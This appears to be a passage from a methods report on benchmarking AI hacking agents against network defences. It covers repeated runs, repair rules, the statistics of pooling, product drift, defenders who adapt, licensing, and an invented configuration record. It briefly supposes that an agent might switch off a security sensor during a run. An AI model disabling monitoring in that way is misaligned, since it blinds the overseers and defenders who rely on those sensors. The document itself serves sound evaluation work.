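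Random assignment doesn't remove the need for repetition. Researchers at Princeton tested 14 AI models in more than 500 benchmark runs, running every task five times. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that the same agent frequently produced different outcomes on the same task under identical conditions. An intrusion trial needs more than five runs per profile to report a useful success rate, as the results below illustrate.

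### Breakdowns and the case against pooling

Networks break during trials, so a protocol has to allow some repairs. But testers may repair the defence when the agent is winning and overlook similar faults when it is losing. Before the first run, they should therefore list the breakdowns that justify a repair and describe each by a technical sign, such as a log server that no longer receives data from any machine.

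Under AMTSO's looser rule, a tester who finds a significant anomaly must try to contact the vendor and debug the problem. AMTSO's example is a detection rate that falls from 90 per cent to 0 between two months. The rule excludes minor variations and normal software bugs. It protects vendors from absurd results, but it may lead testers to use the result to decide whether there is a fault. In an intrusion trial, a tester could mistake an agent's unexpected success for a broken defence.

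If a sensor goes silent, the agent may have switched it off. That would be a loss for the defence, and repairing the sensor would erase the agent's success. To find the cause, the testers need evidence from outside the attacked machine, such as hypervisor logs. If they cannot establish the cause, they can keep the run and report the success rate with and without it.

After a permitted repair, the testers return the defence to its recorded state and restart the whole block, because the fault may have affected earlier runs and a full restart keeps the profiles balanced. The International Network similarly advises evaluators to document a problem, decide whether to rerun the affected portion and record what they did. The testers should also publish the discarded results, since they could otherwise keep restarting until they got the results they wanted.

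Testers cannot repair some faults, such as a wrong firewall rule that everyone overlooked, without changing the recorded configuration. They should either leave the fault in place and disclose it, or correct it and begin a new trial rather than continue the current one.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of its first 10 runs. An engineer then adds a detection rule, and the agent succeeds in 2 of the next 10.

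| Runs | Successes | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new rule | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
| After the new rule | 2 of 10 | 20% | 3–56% |
| Pooled | 8 of 20 | 40% | 19–64% |

The pooled rate of 40 per cent describes neither defence, and it depends on when the engineer acted. With true rates of 60 and 20 per cent, the expected average over 20 runs would be 50 per cent if the engineer added the rule after 15 runs, but 30 per cent if he or she added it after five. Pooling also makes the result look more precise, because the interval for 20 runs is narrower than the interval for either defence alone.

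Someone might reply that the two sets of runs don't differ significantly, so that pooling does no harm. Fisher's exact test supports the first half of that. It assumes that the rule had no effect and asks how often 8 successes, scattered at random over the 20 runs, would split at least as unevenly as 6 and 2:

2 × (13,860 + 1,760 + 66) / 184,756 = 0.17

The figure 184,756 is the number of ways to choose 10 runs out of 20, and the terms in brackets count the choices that include six, seven or eight of the successes. Doubling covers equally uneven splits in the other direction. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in six, so the result is weak evidence that the rule worked.

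It is equally weak evidence that the rule did nothing. Even if the rule had cut the agent's success rate from 60 to 20 per cent, comparing 10 runs before it with 10 after it would give a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05 only about a quarter of the time. With 12 successes in 20 runs before the rule and 4 in 20 after it, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.02. A small trial can therefore fail to detect a large change in the defence, so it is safer to report the two configurations separately whatever the test result.

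With much more data, the testers could analyse all the runs together in a statistical model that estimates the effect of each configuration. In AI 800-3, NIST applies such models, called generalised linear mixed models, to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, and finds that this method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Twenty intrusion runs are too few for much of this analysis, and the testers would still need to know which configuration was in place for each run.

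### Products that update themselves

AMTSO's *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2018) warns that the same test can produce different results at different times because vendors keep updating their products.

The testers should pin every version the product lets them pin, which means setting it to stay on that version until the trial ends. AMTSO considers it unfair to withhold updates from some products in a test but not others, so a tester who pins one has to pin them all. A product that is two weeks out of date is still fairly realistic, but one that has missed six months of updates is not, so a long trial may have to report several periods separately.

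Pinning usually covers only the parts installed on the customer's machines, so the vendor can still change the analysis on its servers. Switching off the server-based part, as the researchers did with one feature of Microsoft Defender, makes the defence more stable but weaker than what customers have. Leaving it on is more realistic, but the testers then have to log every visible update and check for hidden ones.

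AMTSO's ban on interference only partly prevents changes to the defence during a trial. Vendors may not revise a product during a test with the "specific intent" of affecting the result, but they may continue to issue standard updates for all customers. A vendor could see a new attack in the data from the test network and send every customer a rule against it, just as it would after a real attack. The standard would allow this, even though it would change the defence partway through the trial.

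Testers can detect such drift by running the same scripted attack, with the same commands in the same order, at the start and end of the trial. A change in the alerts or blocks then suggests that the defence has changed. They need to run the script several times at both the start and the end, because some products react differently from one run to the next. If a script of 40 actions triggers 30, 31 and 30 alerts at the start and 35, 36 and 35 at the end, the product has probably changed.

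Two sets of replays can show that something changed but not when. Adding a replay after each block narrows down the time of the change. Suppose a trial has six blocks of four runs, and the alerts rise between the replays after the third and fourth blocks. The first 12 runs used the old configuration and the last eight used the new one. The four runs in between could have used either, so the testers should report them separately unless the product's logs show when the update happened.

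A replay reveals only changes that affect how the product handles the scripted commands, so the script should cover a wide range of techniques. The testers should keep the script secret from the vendor and give its files new hashes for each replay, because a cloud service may recognise a file it has already analysed. Repeating part of the harmless workload at the same points would show whether the product had also started raising more false alarms.

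The attacking agent can also change during the trial if its model runs on a provider's servers. The International Network lists changes by the provider among the reasons a model may perform worse than expected, and suggests comparing early results with published ones. To detect such changes in an intrusion trial, the agent could attempt the same few hacking exercises before the first block and after the last. An AI defender needs an equivalent check.

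### Real defenders adapt

A drawback of freezing the configuration is that it overstates how often an agent could break into the same company. A competent security team would not leave its defences unchanged through 24 attacks. After the first break-in, it would look for the cause and write a rule to address it.

The objection is weaker against a trial that treats each run as a first attack. An intruder attacking a company for the first time faces whatever defence is in place that day, and 24 runs against restored copies of the network give an estimate of how often such an intruder gets through. Clearing the agent's memory keeps each run a first attack. If the defenders could learn from earlier runs while the agent forgot them, the trial would favour the defence.

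Adaptation within a run is different, because a security team responds to an intruder who is still inside. The testers can allow this if they decide beforehand how the defenders may adapt. The written procedure might let defenders isolate a machine, lock an account or block an address, but not write new detection rules. An AI defender can make the same decisions within the limits of its recorded prompt and permissions. After the run, the testers undo everything it did.

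Human defenders are harder to reset because they remember attacks from earlier runs. The testers can bring in different people for each run, or rotate several teams in a random order and record who was on duty. Neither method makes the teams identical, so some of the variation between runs will come from the staff.

To measure how well a company holds out against repeated attacks, testers should study whole campaigns. A campaign might consist of five attempts in a row, where the defenders can write rules between attempts and the agent can keep its notes. Each campaign counts as one result because its attempts depend on one another. Ten campaigns would require 50 runs, so few testers would start here.

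Testers can learn what tuning achieves more cheaply by adding a tuned arm, a second set of runs with an improved defence. After the frozen runs, engineers receive the logs and a fixed amount of time to write rules. The new configuration must meet the original alert limit, and the testers then freeze and record it as they did the first.

Testers must run the tuned defence against new variants of the attack, because rules written for an observed command often fail against a different one. For an AI agent, they can vary the starting point, the network's weaknesses and the target's location. They should run the old configuration on the same variants. Suppose the agent succeeded in 6 of 12 runs in the main trial, and on the variants it succeeds in 7 of 12 against the old defence and 4 of 12 against the tuned one. Testers should compare the 4 with the 7 rather than the 6, because the new networks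 may have been easier to attack. With so few runs, even that difference could easily be chance.

Publishing the frozen and tuned results side by side would give readers much the same choice as SPEC's base and peak results.

### Cost and permission to publish

The record itself is cheap, since it consists mostly of exported files. Repeated runs and human defenders account for most of the expense. If each of 24 runs takes 15 hours and three analysts are on duty throughout, they work:

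24 × 15 × 3 = 1,080 hours

That is 27 working weeks of 40 hours for one profile each in half of the runs. Adding machines is easier than adding analysts, because identical copies of the network can run at the same time. Running copies in parallel also shortens the trial, which leaves less time for products to drift.

The International Network does not say which practices evaluators with little money should prioritize. For intrusion trials, it makes sense to cut the hardened profile before cutting the configuration record, and to cut human defenders before cutting repeated runs. Evaluators can answer a narrow question properly by testing one well-documented default configuration, but they would learn very little about any of four profiles from three runs each.

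Licences can be a greater obstacle than money. A licence agreement may forbid customers from publishing test results without the vendor's consent, and a vendor that expects a bad result has little reason to agree. AMTSO's standard lets testers include a product against its vendor's wishes and forbids participating vendors from interfering with the use of legally obtained products. But AMTSO is an industry body, so its rules don't entitle a tester to break a contract, and a participating vendor that refuses access may lose only its status as a participant.

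The testers should therefore obtain written permission before the freeze, and it should cover any results. If a vendor could withdraw consent after seeing the results, the public would mostly read about the trials in which the product did well. AMTSO also requires testers to state how they obtained the products and licences, so readers can judge how much the vendor was involved.

If the vendor refuses, the testers can choose another commercial product or an open-source one. They could also withhold the product's name, if the licence allows it, but then nobody else could repeat the trial. If only the rules are confidential, the testers can publish hashes of the rule files and give the files to an outside reviewer who has agreed to keep them secret.

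### A configuration record for an invented trial

The trial below measures how often one AI agent can take over a file server in a small company's network. All names and figures are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Independent laboratory chose all settings. EDR vendor advised until 28 February; laboratory accepted five of its seven suggestions |
| Freeze | 1 March, 12:00; first run on 8 March |
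| Network | 20 machines: 16 workstations, three servers, one domain controller. Snapshot hash 41c7…d2 |
| EDR product | NorthGate EDR, console 7.4.2, sensor 7.4.1; both pinned. Vendor's cloud analysis on; cannot be pinned |
| Default profile | Settings as installed. Policy file hash 9f3c…e1; blocking on for known malware, other detections report only |
| Hardened profile | Vendor's public guide of 10 January. Policy file hash b806…4a; blocking on for malware, password theft and suspicious scripts |
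| Rules | 412 active, 19 exclusions, the same in both profiles. Rule file hash 2ad5…90 |
| Log sources | Process starts, logins, script text, file changes on servers, network connections |
| Staff | No human responders. One technician watches for listed breakdowns and may not act on alerts |
| AI defender | Model Warden-3, build 0217, from one named provider. Prompt hash 77e0…bc. Starts 30 minutes before the agent |
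| Permitted adaptation | AI defender may isolate machines and lock accounts during a run. It may not write or edit rules |
| Harmless workload | Simulated office work and administrators' scripts for five days. Limit 10 alerts; default profile raised 4, hardened 9 |
| Calibration attacks | 12 scripted attacks and two rehearsals with an older agent; none appears in the trial |
| Assignment | 24 runs in six blocks of four; two runs per profile in each block, in random order |
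| Reset after each run | Restore snapshot; clear agent's memory and files, AI defender's memory, old alerts and risk scores |
| Breakdowns that allow a repair | Log server receives no data for 10 minutes; a physical host fails; the agent's connection to its model fails for 30 minutes. Excludes anything the agent caused |
| Drift check | Script of 40 actions: three replays before block 1, one between blocks, three after block 6. A change of more than two alerts starts a separate set of results |
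| Tuned arm | After block 6: two engineers, two days, same alert limit. Then 12 runs each for the old and tuned hardened profiles on altered networks |
| Publication | Vendor consented in writing on 20 February to publication of any result. Rules stay with an outside reviewer |
| Log during the trial | 14 March: log server's disk failed in the second run of block 3. Technician replaced it and restarted the block; the two discarded runs (one success) appear separately. Replays: 30, 31, 30 alerts at the start; 30, 31, 30, 30, 31 between blocks; 31, 30, 30 at the end |
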